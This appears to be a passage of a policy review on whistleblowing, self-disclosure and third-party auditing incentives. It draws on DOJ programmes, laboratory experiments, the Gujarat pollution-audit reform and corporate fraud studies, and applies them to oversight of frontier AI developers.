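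A company or regulator could encourage managers to pass on reports of their own failures by promising them leniency. Angelucci and Han study a similar problem, in which employees who caused the harm can confess, and ask whether the authority should reduce the penalty for the employee, the employer or both. US award programmes are less lenient. The Department of Justice may reduce an award if the whistleblower shares the blame or oversaw the misconduct as a manager. This limits how much people can profit from breaches they helped to cause, but it also gives managers, who often have the best evidence, less reason to come forward.

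### The race to the Justice Department

Since August 2024 the Justice Department has offered rewards to both whistleblowers and companies for disclosing corporate crime. Under a three-year pilot programme, whistleblowers can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million in forfeited proceeds if they bring information the government does not already have, as Cruz Melendez, Good and Rawcliffe explain in *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*. A company that discloses its own crime, cooperates and repairs the damage can expect to escape prosecution, but normally only if it reports the crime before the department learns of it. Each therefore has a reason to report first, and Debevoise expects more employees to go to the department without telling their companies.

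Two exceptions reduce the pressure to reach the Department of Justice first. An employee who complains internally first has 120 days to go to the department without losing priority, and may get a larger award for doing so, according to *DOJ's Much-Anticipated Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program Is Off to the Races* (2024). Under the department's *Temporary Amendment to the Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a company that reports within 120 days of the internal complaint can still expect to escape prosecution, even if the employee reached the department first. In March 2026 the department tightened this rule and extended its leniency policy to nearly all corporate crime. Companies must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable", and within 120 days at the latest, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate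 Enforcement Policy*.

The race gives companies a reason to disclose because it raises their chance of being caught. A company that reports in good faith but fails to meet the conditions for full leniency can still get 50% to 75% off its fine. Leaving reputation aside, reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above 50% with the smaller discount, or 25% with the larger one. The chance may be well below that for a secret crime, but it may be high enough if an employee has already complained and could earn money by exposing the crime. The deadline also gives senior leaders a reason to punish managers who filter complaints, since the company may lose its leniency if a manager holds one back for four months.

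The race extends to few AI breaches, because breaking a published safety policy is often not a crime. Where a breach is also a crime, disclosing it only to regulators or state governments generally does not qualify a company for the department's leniency, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. To seek that leniency, a developer that reported an incident to California as state law requires would still have to tell federal prosecutors separately.

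### Outsiders who depend on the company

An outside evaluator has no manager inside the company but may need its money. Suppose an evaluator hopes to renew its contract with a developer for four years at $500,000 a year, or $2 million in total. If reporting a breach would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, it would cost the evaluator $800,000 on average. Suppose also that if the evaluator keeps quiet and someone else exposes the breach, the evaluator would lose $5 million of business from clients who no longer trust it. Reporting would then cost less than keeping quiet only if the chance of exposure is above 16%.

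Evaluators that charge nothing face the same problem if they need the developer's permission to study its models. An academic group that loses access may lose its research programme, and a journalist may lose interviews. The problem is worse because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with three clients risks far more by offending one of them than an accounting firm with a thousand does. Safety auditors will have this conflict of interest if the developers they audit decide whether to hire and keep them.

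The obvious remedy is for someone else to choose the evaluator and pay a fixed fee, which economists tested with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Guaranteed access for a set term would have a similar effect for unpaid evaluators. A public regulator can have the same conflict of interest. In the model in *Media and responsible AI governance*, regulators earn more when more people adopt AI, for example because taxes on AI sales fund them. Such a regulator loses income when it warns people away from a product.

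### Scrutiny by the media

Journalists can investigate without the developer's money, but someone else has to pay for the work. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which users pay. Developers choose whether to make safe products, which cost more to make. Users gain from safe products and lose more from unsafe ones. They can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for the advice of a careful media outlet, or follow a free outlet that guesses. Over time, developers and users copy others who are doing better.

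In one version, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs 0.2, and the careful outlet is right 90% of the time. If every user follows that outlet, a safe developer earns 0.16 on average (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2) and an unsafe one earns 0.04 (0.1 × 0.4), so being safe earns more. If users follow the outlet that guesses, a safe developer earns 0 on average and an unsafe one earns 0.2.

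Once most developers are safe, however, users have little reason to pay for advice. Someone who adopts everything earns 0.4, while someone who pays 0.05 for the careful outlet earns 0.31, partly because the outlet wrongly warns against some safe products. Users stop paying, unsafe developers return, and the advice becomes valuable again. When half of the developers are safe at the start, this cycle repeats indefinitely. When only 45% are, every developer ends up unsafe and nobody adopts AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting points with somewhat different costs, and 38.6% ended this way. Simulations with small populations, in which people occasionally try something new at random, could recover from the collapse.

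Outlets in *Media and responsible AI governance* care about their reputations and, unlike those in that model, decide whether to investigate. In one of its settings, a correct recommendation earns an outlet 1, a mistake loses it 1, and a guess is wrong half the time. Guessing therefore earns nothing on average, while investigating earns 1 minus its cost if every user follows the outlet's advice. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the advice, and one that costs 5 is never worthwhile.

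Both models make scrutiny look easier than it is. They assume that an outlet willing to pay for an investigation can find out whether a developer is safe, either always or nine times out of ten. They also assume that a product's users bear the harm and can punish the developer by not adopting it. Neither assumption fits an AI system that a company uses only internally, or a breach whose victims are not customers.

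Both models also omit insiders, who can make an investigation far cheaper and more accurate. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues themselves cite Vox's investigation of OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which relied on leaked documents.

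## Experiments on obedience, whistleblowing and auditing

In 2012 the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange published an experiment in which people could obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it. The participants were 149 undergraduates at VU University Amsterdam, who received €7 or course credit. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of them to name a few fellow students and then described his research on sensory deprivation. He said that six people in an earlier trial had panicked, that some had hallucinated, and that he had carried on when two of them asked to stop. He now wanted to repeat the trial with students, and he asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading the ones they had named to take part. The message had to include at least two words from a short list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the harm.

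The next room held a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a university committee that was still deciding whether to approve the research. Participants who thought the research broke ethical rules could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. The experimenter left participants alone for three minutes to think and later for seven minutes to write.

Of the 149 students, 114 wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 refused and reported nothing, and 14 reported the experimenter. Nine of those 14 also wrote the message, so 123 students did what he asked. Only five of the 26 students who refused also reported him. The researchers suggest that many of the others saw refusing as the moral act and did not consider doing more. An employee who declines to work on a dangerous project may likewise feel that the matter is settled, although the project continues without them.

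The researchers also described the situation in detail to 138 other students at the same university and asked them what they and the average student would do.

| | Comply | Refuse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What other students predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What they predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

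The students were too optimistic about others, and even more so about themselves. So if an AI company asks its staff whether they would report a breach, far more will probably say yes than would actually report one.

The 9% figure is uncertain. The experimenter had said the committee knew about the suffering, so some students may have thought a form would add nothing. But the form was anonymous and the people at risk were the students' own acquaintances, so fear of retaliation can explain little of the failure to report. The experiment found no significant personality differences among students who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported, but with only 14 reporters it could easily have missed some.

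People are much more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017) describes a follow-up with 600 students at the University of Palermo, in six groups of about 100. It measured refusal but not reporting. Of the students who were alone with the experimenter, 21% refused to write the message. When two actors posing as students objected aloud and refused, 76% of the real participants refused too. Stanley Milgram had seen the same pattern in the 1960s, when he told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% obeyed, but only 10% did after watching others rebel.

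Merely hearing about a refusal had little effect. When the Palermo experimenter mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% refused, which is not statistically different from 21%. If this holds in companies, an objection from a colleague in the same meeting will encourage employees far more than news of a resignation elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether the actors set an example or made it embarrassing to obey in front of them.

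Inconvenience also led more participants to refuse than ethical concerns alone did. When the experimenter added that participants would have to attend a series of long meetings, 59% refused. One of them said that the research was valuable but the meetings were not worth it. In another group, a professor first asked the students to testify falsely against a colleague. Nearly all refused, and of those, 42% then refused the experimenter as well.

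### Rewards, approval and protection

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested how money and public opinion affect reporting in an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each simulated firm had a manager and two employees, and six other participants in each session played the public. The manager could break the law to double the firm's shared fund, but doing so cost each member of the public $1. Employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and returned nothing to the public. In half of the treatments, an employee who reported also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50.

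Butler and colleagues varied two other conditions. Members of the public either knew that the manager's crime cost them money or knew only that managers could break the law. In some treatments, the public could also send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and employees knew this before deciding whether to report. The table gives the share of employees who were willing to do so.

| Treatment | No reward | Reward |
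|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings. They had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew about its loss but could not send messages to employees. The money may have displaced a moral motive there, but Butler and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this. The prospect of messages reduced reporting when the public was unaware of its loss. It increased reporting when the public was aware, but only if there was also a reward. Employees seem to have expected thanks only from people who knew that someone had harmed them.

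Many AI breaches resemble the first two rows, since a skipped safety test may not injure anyone who could later be grateful to the whistleblower. For such breaches, the results support offering rewards and some protection from publicity. But each percentage in the table comes from only 20 to 34 employees, and only about 8% of managers broke the law, too few to show whether rewards deterred lawbreaking. Butler and colleagues also found that employees were less willing to report if their firm had done well relative to their own performance in an earlier team task, perhaps because they felt indebted to their colleagues.

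Rewards can also reduce reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Fiorin offered some employees money for reporting absences and showed some examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Among those who saw the penalties, 15% reported an absence without a reward, and offering one reduced reporting. Fiorin concludes that these employees wanted less absence but disliked taking money for harming their peers. The accused in the Santa Barbara experiment was a manager, so a reward may work better for exposing a company's leaders than for exposing a teammate.

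*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studied protection from dismissal with about 650 participants at the University of Hamburg. Participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four: an employer who could break a rule, an employee who could report it, a prosecutor who could investigate, and a third party who suffered the harm. Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement, so their employer gained by dismissing them whether or not they reported anything. In one treatment the employer could dismiss any employee, while in another, employees who filed a report kept their jobs even if the report was false.

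| | No protection | Protection for all who report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a real breach | 76% | 97% |
| Less productive employees who reported a breach that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported a real breach | 64% | 89% |
| More productive employees who reported a breach that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
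| Breaches that remained undetected | 29% | 38% |

Whistleblower protection increased both true and false reports, but false ones more. Prosecutors then investigated a smaller share of reports, so the extra reports did not expose more breaches, and employers broke the rule no less often than before.

The prosecutors' caution made financial sense. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, 20 for ignoring a guilty one and 10 for investigating a guilty one, so investigating reports was worthwhile only if more than two thirds of them were true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection but only 58% with it.

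False reports are only part of the explanation. In a further treatment, employees kept their jobs only if an investigation confirmed the breach. False reports became much rarer, and employees still reported between 80% and 92% of real breaches. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports, although 76% were true, compared with 93% when nobody had protection. Prosecutors may have distrusted protected employees more than the evidence justified.

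Protecting only those whose reports prove true could leave real employees waiting a long time for protection, though the rule looks attractive in the laboratory, where an investigation settles the matter at once. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German nurse who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her.

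The number of false reports also depends on the job market. The more productive employees had less reason to invent a breach, and AI researchers who are hard to replace resemble them. A false report in the experiment cost nothing and could save a job, but outside the lab it can ruin a career, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports there. In another pair of treatments, where replacements were no better than the less productive employees, protection raised the reporting of real breaches from about half to more than 90%. Employers of the less productive employees also broke the rule less often, in 32% of rounds instead of 50%.

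*The incentives matrix*, by Feldman and Lobel, uses experimental surveys of a representative sample to compare a wider range of legal tools: rewards, liability for staying silent, duties to report, and protection. A survey can cover many more rules than a laboratory can, because a small change to the scenario creates a new treatment. But respondents are predicting what they would do, as the 138 students in Amsterdam were. Their predictions may still identify the better of two rules if people overestimate their own courage equally under both, though they are a poor guide to how many reports either rule would produce.

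### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The most useful experiment on third-party reports took place in working factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to send the state regulator an annual audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. As safeguards, audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

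These rules did not produce honest audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the audits unreliable and barely read them. The industry went to court to have them abolished, arguing that nobody followed up on them.

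Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

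Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits indicated, probably because the auditors found it cheaper to invent an acceptable figure than to measure a very low one. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

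The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, with auditors under the new rules placing 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This matters for AI because developers often point to an evaluator's good reputation, and in Gujarat the same firm's honesty depended on who hired it.

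The plants responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the highest readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

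Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were severe, such as a threat of closure or an order to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, under 10% of responses were severe. Accurate audits changed behaviour where plants expected serious consequences. Similarly, an AI evaluator's honest report may achieve little if nobody would penalise the developer for what it reveals.

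Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can simply keep the money. Checks give only a weak incentive if plants can still choose an auditor known for leniency. Random assignment is not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of taking readings.

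They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. Two years may be too short to judge it, because the colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Under both sets of rules, around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and better auditors cannot help if a plant ignores the requirement.

Frontier AI developers that hire their own safety auditors to meet the White House deadline will begin with roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Copying the reform exactly might not suit them, though. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so assignments of more than a year may work better in complex industries, and the same is probably true of AI. They also think that concern for their reputations gives auditors better incentives in a market with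 only a few firms, but that recent American experience shows this isn't reliable without oversight.

### From the experiments to AI companies

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how AI developers or other technology workers respond to a breach. Participants in the existing experiments are mostly students, along with Afghan civil servants and Indian auditors.

The students had little to lose. Reporting cost $2.50 in Santa Barbara, and dismissal cost a Hamburg employee about €2.70 if that round counted towards payment. In real life, whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample. This risk should make AI employees more reluctant to report than the students were. But employees may believe they are preventing a far greater harm, and they usually have weeks rather than minutes to decide, so it is hard to say whether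 the laboratory rates are too high or too low. In Amsterdam, most students stayed silent even when reporting was anonymous and free, so a company that eliminated retaliation should still not expect to hear about every breach.

In the laboratory, participants could report whatever they knew, and the Hamburg prosecutors learned the truth whenever they investigated. An employee of an AI company, however, may first have to work out whether the evidence is a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists trade secrecy and copyright law among the possible obstacles to disclosure and treats them as a reason to pay more attention to whistleblowing. Whoever receives the report may also struggle to check it, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

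The Hamburg payoffs show why access to evidence is valuable. If each investigation had cost the prosecutors 10 points less, investigating would have been worthwhile when just over a third of reports were true, instead of two thirds. A regulator that can easily inspect a developer's records can follow up doubtful reports, and could then offer employees broad protection without being overwhelmed by false alarms.

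Breaches were also unusually easy to recognise. The Santa Barbara instructions described the manager's choice as breaking the law, and in Hamburg a fictitious law forbade the harmful option. The situation in Amsterdam was less clear because the committee had not yet decided, but nearly everyone who read a description of it said they would not comply. Employees working on AI may have to apply much vaguer rules, so even those willing to report a breach may not recognise one.

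The same difficulty would affect checks on AI auditors. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. A second team can also repeat an AI test, perhaps more cheaply, if it has access to the same version of the model. But it may get a different result because it tried harder to draw out the model's abilities, so a mismatch would not prove that the first team was dishonest. Checks would be more conclusive on plain facts, such as whether a test took place, when, and on which model. There are far too few frontier developers to split into two groups, as Duflo and colleagues did with the plants, but a regulator could randomly choose which of each developer's tests a second team repeats.

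## Records of who uncovers wrongdoing in other industries

Records of real scandals show who exposed the wrongdoing and what happened to them afterwards. Some of the most detailed evidence concerns corporate fraud in the United States.

### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, because a serious fraud at a large company almost always leads to one. They then removed smaller and foreign companies, cases that courts dismissed and cases that settled for less than $3 million. The frauds remain allegations, since companies nearly always settle such cases without admitting guilt.

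For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the events that exposed the wrongdoing. Sometimes the press had called someone else the whistleblower. In the case of the energy company Enron, the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

The company's management or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds (30%). Employees exposed 26 (12%), and outsiders exposed the other 126 (58%). Most of the companies that revealed their own fraud did so after a change of management or during a financial crisis, so few of these disclosures seem to have been voluntary. The table covers the 152 frauds that employees or outsiders exposed. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

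| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 16% |
| News media | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 3% | 4% |
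| Law firms | 3% | 2% |

Auditors and the SEC, which have official duties to check companies' accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. Employees may have exposed more, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an investor. The figure for short sellers is also uncertain, because they seldom identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues therefore inferred 17 of the 22 cases attributed to them from unusual trading before the news broke.

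Some of these groups have little opportunity to watch AI developers. Short sellers and analysts, who together exposed 28% of the frauds, mostly follow companies whose shares trade publicly. Industry regulators often came across fraud while using their powers to demand records for other purposes, and few regulators have such routine access to AI companies. Journalists cover AI, but from the table they appear to uncover mostly the largest scandals.

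### Access, rewards and the cost of reporting

Most of the employees and auditors who exposed a fraud learned of it from the company's private information. Dyck and colleagues estimate that groups without such access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. When they weighted the cases by size, this difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because outsiders have more reason to investigate large frauds. This is mildly encouraging for outside scrutiny of the largest AI companies. However, accounting fraud often leaves traces in published accounts, while a skipped safety test may leave none that outsiders can see.

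Money also seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. This gives employees a much better chance of a reward in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for regulation and for flatter management structures, which may let more employees see what executives do. Health care also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards don't appear to have led to many false claims.

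These results agree with most of the Santa Barbara experiment, in which a reward usually made employees more willing to report. But judging by the percentages, employees exposed only about seven of about 17 health care frauds, so a few different cases could change the result. The rewards were also far larger than any laboratory experiment could offer. Three of the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting up to ten years.

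Most employees gained nothing comparable. More than a third hid their identity, and 82% of those whose names became known said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Half of the 16 auditors that exposed a client's fraud soon lost that client, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. The auditors that exposed fraud didn't win significantly more new clients. AI evaluators therefore have good reason to worry about losing access or contracts.

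Journalists did better. A year after exposing a fraud, 18% held a better job, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar positions. None held a worse job, compared with 12% of the colleagues. The comparison included only 17 journalists, but it suggests that exposing a fraud helps a career when finding wrongdoing is part of the job.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of public companies more protection from dismissal and required a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the protection had not encouraged employees to come forward. They suggest that job protection does not prevent ostracism or a stalled career, and is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt. But auditors' share also rose from 6% to 24%, which reduced the share left for everyone else. Without the auditors'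 cases, employees' share fell only from 19% to 17%. This smaller drop shows no improvement, but it is weak evidence that the protection failed.

The same act took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to independent directors. The rise in auditors' share fits the result from Gujarat, where auditors became more honest when the plants no longer chose them. The act changed several other things for auditors, though, and they had just watched one of the largest accounting firms collapse.

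### How much fraud remains hidden

Arthur Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large US public companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, journalists, investors and directors became suspicious of Andersen's other clients, which also had to find new auditors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

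Suppose that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did. If investigators then find fraud at 3% of the former clients but at only 1% of other companies, they are finding the other companies' frauds a third as often. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, the detection probability at the other companies is one third:

detection probability = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

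The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The ratio was 0.29 for fraud that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement. Their best estimate, based on the first two measures, is that 33% of fraud comes to light (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

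Eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from before the scandal gave no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the former clients were no longer significantly more likely to get caught. The method assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at these companies, which is almost certainly false. If some frauds stayed hidden, the true detection probability is lower than one third. The estimate could also be too low, because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that other auditors would have thought unnecessary, and the method would count those corrections as hidden misconduct discovered.

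If a third of frauds are discovered and employees expose 12% of those, employees expose about 4% of all frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies define fraud differently. But few frauds are possible without several employees knowing, so in most cases people who knew either said nothing or told someone who kept it quiet.

There is no such estimate for AI. The closest parallel to Andersen's collapse may be Anthropic's review of its test runs, which followed events at OpenAI and found three intrusions that the company had missed. A regulator could produce an estimate deliberately by thoroughly examining a random sample of each developer's records. If developers had already reported only one in five of the breaches found in the sample, they would probably be reporting at most about one in five overall.

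### Why famous whistleblowers are a poor sample

In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, yet employees exposed only 17% of the frauds in the table above. Dyck and colleagues started from a list of frauds and asked who had exposed them, whereas Beri and Baker started from a list of whistleblowers, a word people seldom use for a regulator or a short seller. Their figure therefore shows that most well-known whistleblowers are insiders, not that insiders expose most wrongdoing. Even in the SEC's whistleblower programme, only 62% of whistleblowers were insiders, according to figures Beri and Baker cite.

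Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, using interviews and news reports. Many of their results are ranges because some facts were unclear. For example, 57% of the whistleblowers clearly suffered retaliation, or 67% if all the unclear cases are counted as retaliation.

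Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). At least four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, but between 17% and 30% found that whistleblowing helped their careers. The wrongdoing was usually still going on when they reported it, and at least two thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering it. At least two thirds of the cases involved organisations that had faced an earlier whistleblower.

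Because the sample contains only famous, successful cases, each figure may be distorted in a different way.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | How the sample may distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Retaliation attracts press coverage, which raises the figure, but people whom it silenced are missing |
| Made first report inside the organisation | 50% | Probably too low, because a problem that a manager fixes seldom becomes news |
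| Made last report to an outside party | At least 83% | Probably too high, for the same reason |
| Had a financial motive | 27% | Only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so more might respond if rewards were common |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% | People prefer to describe their motives as moral, although Beri and Baker checked for this |

The sample is also small. Even if it had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, the margin of error on a figure near 50% would be about 18 percentage points. Some of the patterns do appear elsewhere, however. Beri and Baker note that a study of British whistleblowers, which did not select famous cases, also found that people turned to more independent recipients over time.

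The most useful comparison would be between whistleblowers and colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about such colleagues but had too little information to publish it. Without that comparison, even if 87% of whistleblowers had moral objections, those objections may not explain why they reported, because just as many of their silent colleagues may have shared them.

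### What a busy hotline means

Most internal reports never reach a newspaper or a court. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed roughly 22% of the frauds. This is close to the 17% that Dyck and colleagues found, although most of the association's cases were much smaller.

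The survey covers only frauds that someone found, and it mainly concerns people who steal from their own employer. An employer generally wants to hear about theft, but it may not want to hear about a breach that helped it release a product sooner. An AI company may therefore be less receptive to tips about its safety breaches than the survey suggests.

The number of reports a company's hotline receives is easy to misread. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied US companies that used a hotline from NAVEX Global, a large provider. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and smaller government fines.

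Suppose one company has 40 breaches a year and its employees report 10% of them, while another has 20 and its employees report 60%. The first company receives four reports and the second receives twelve, although the second has half as many breaches. The second can also correct more problems before they lead to lawsuits. A busy hotline can therefore be a sign that employees trust the company to act on reports and not to punish the people who make them.

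This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. A sudden rise in reports may also mean something has gone wrong. An AI company could make its figures more informative by publishing how many reports it confirmed, how long it took to respond and how many employees later left. A low number of reports isn't reassuring on its own, and if executives' bonuses depended on keeping it low, managers would have another reason to discourage complaints.

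### Companies that disclosed environmental violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that report their own violations, an example of the leniency that Kaplow and Shavell modelled. To qualify under this "Audit Policy", according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a company must discover the violation through its own voluntary monitoring, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. It must also report the violation before the EPA would probably have found it, and must not have committed a similar one in the past few years.

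Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to install legally required pollution controls, but companies used the policy more often to disclose breaches of reporting rules than serious emissions.

In a related article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The economic models of leniency predict this. But not all research on the policy found a link between inspections and disclosure.

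To see whether disclosure led to better conduct, Toffel and Short looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from tanks. Facilities that disclosed a violation had fewer of these accidents afterwards, and regulators inspected them less often. But the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities that already had clean records, and there was no sign of either among those with a history of violations. The later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concluded that disclosers did improve and that the lighter enforcement they received was justified.

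Regulators did not always know how to interpret a disclosure. One EPA inspector told the researchers that it would make her less suspicious of a company, while another said it would make him more suspicious, because a company that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others. In practice, regulators seem to have trusted disclosures from companies that already had good records.

Facilities chose whether to take part, so a new manager who cared about safety might explain both the disclosure and the fall in accidents. Facilities also report their own toxic releases, although a company that had just invited the EPA's attention would take a risk by hiding one. A later study by Short and Toffel supports continued oversight. It found, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, that regulators' monitoring did more than their threats to make companies keep promises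 to police themselves.

An AI regulator would find it harder to sort disclosures this way because it would have no long record of past inspections. The EPA's leniency also excluded violations that had caused serious harm or might have created an imminent and substantial danger. If an AI regulator copied that exclusion, companies would have the least reason to report their most harmful or dangerous breaches, which are the ones the public most needs to know about.

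### Near misses in aviation

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, launched a programme for reporting mistakes that could have caused an accident but didn't. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons.

NASA cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence. The FAA has promised not to use reports sent to NASA against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

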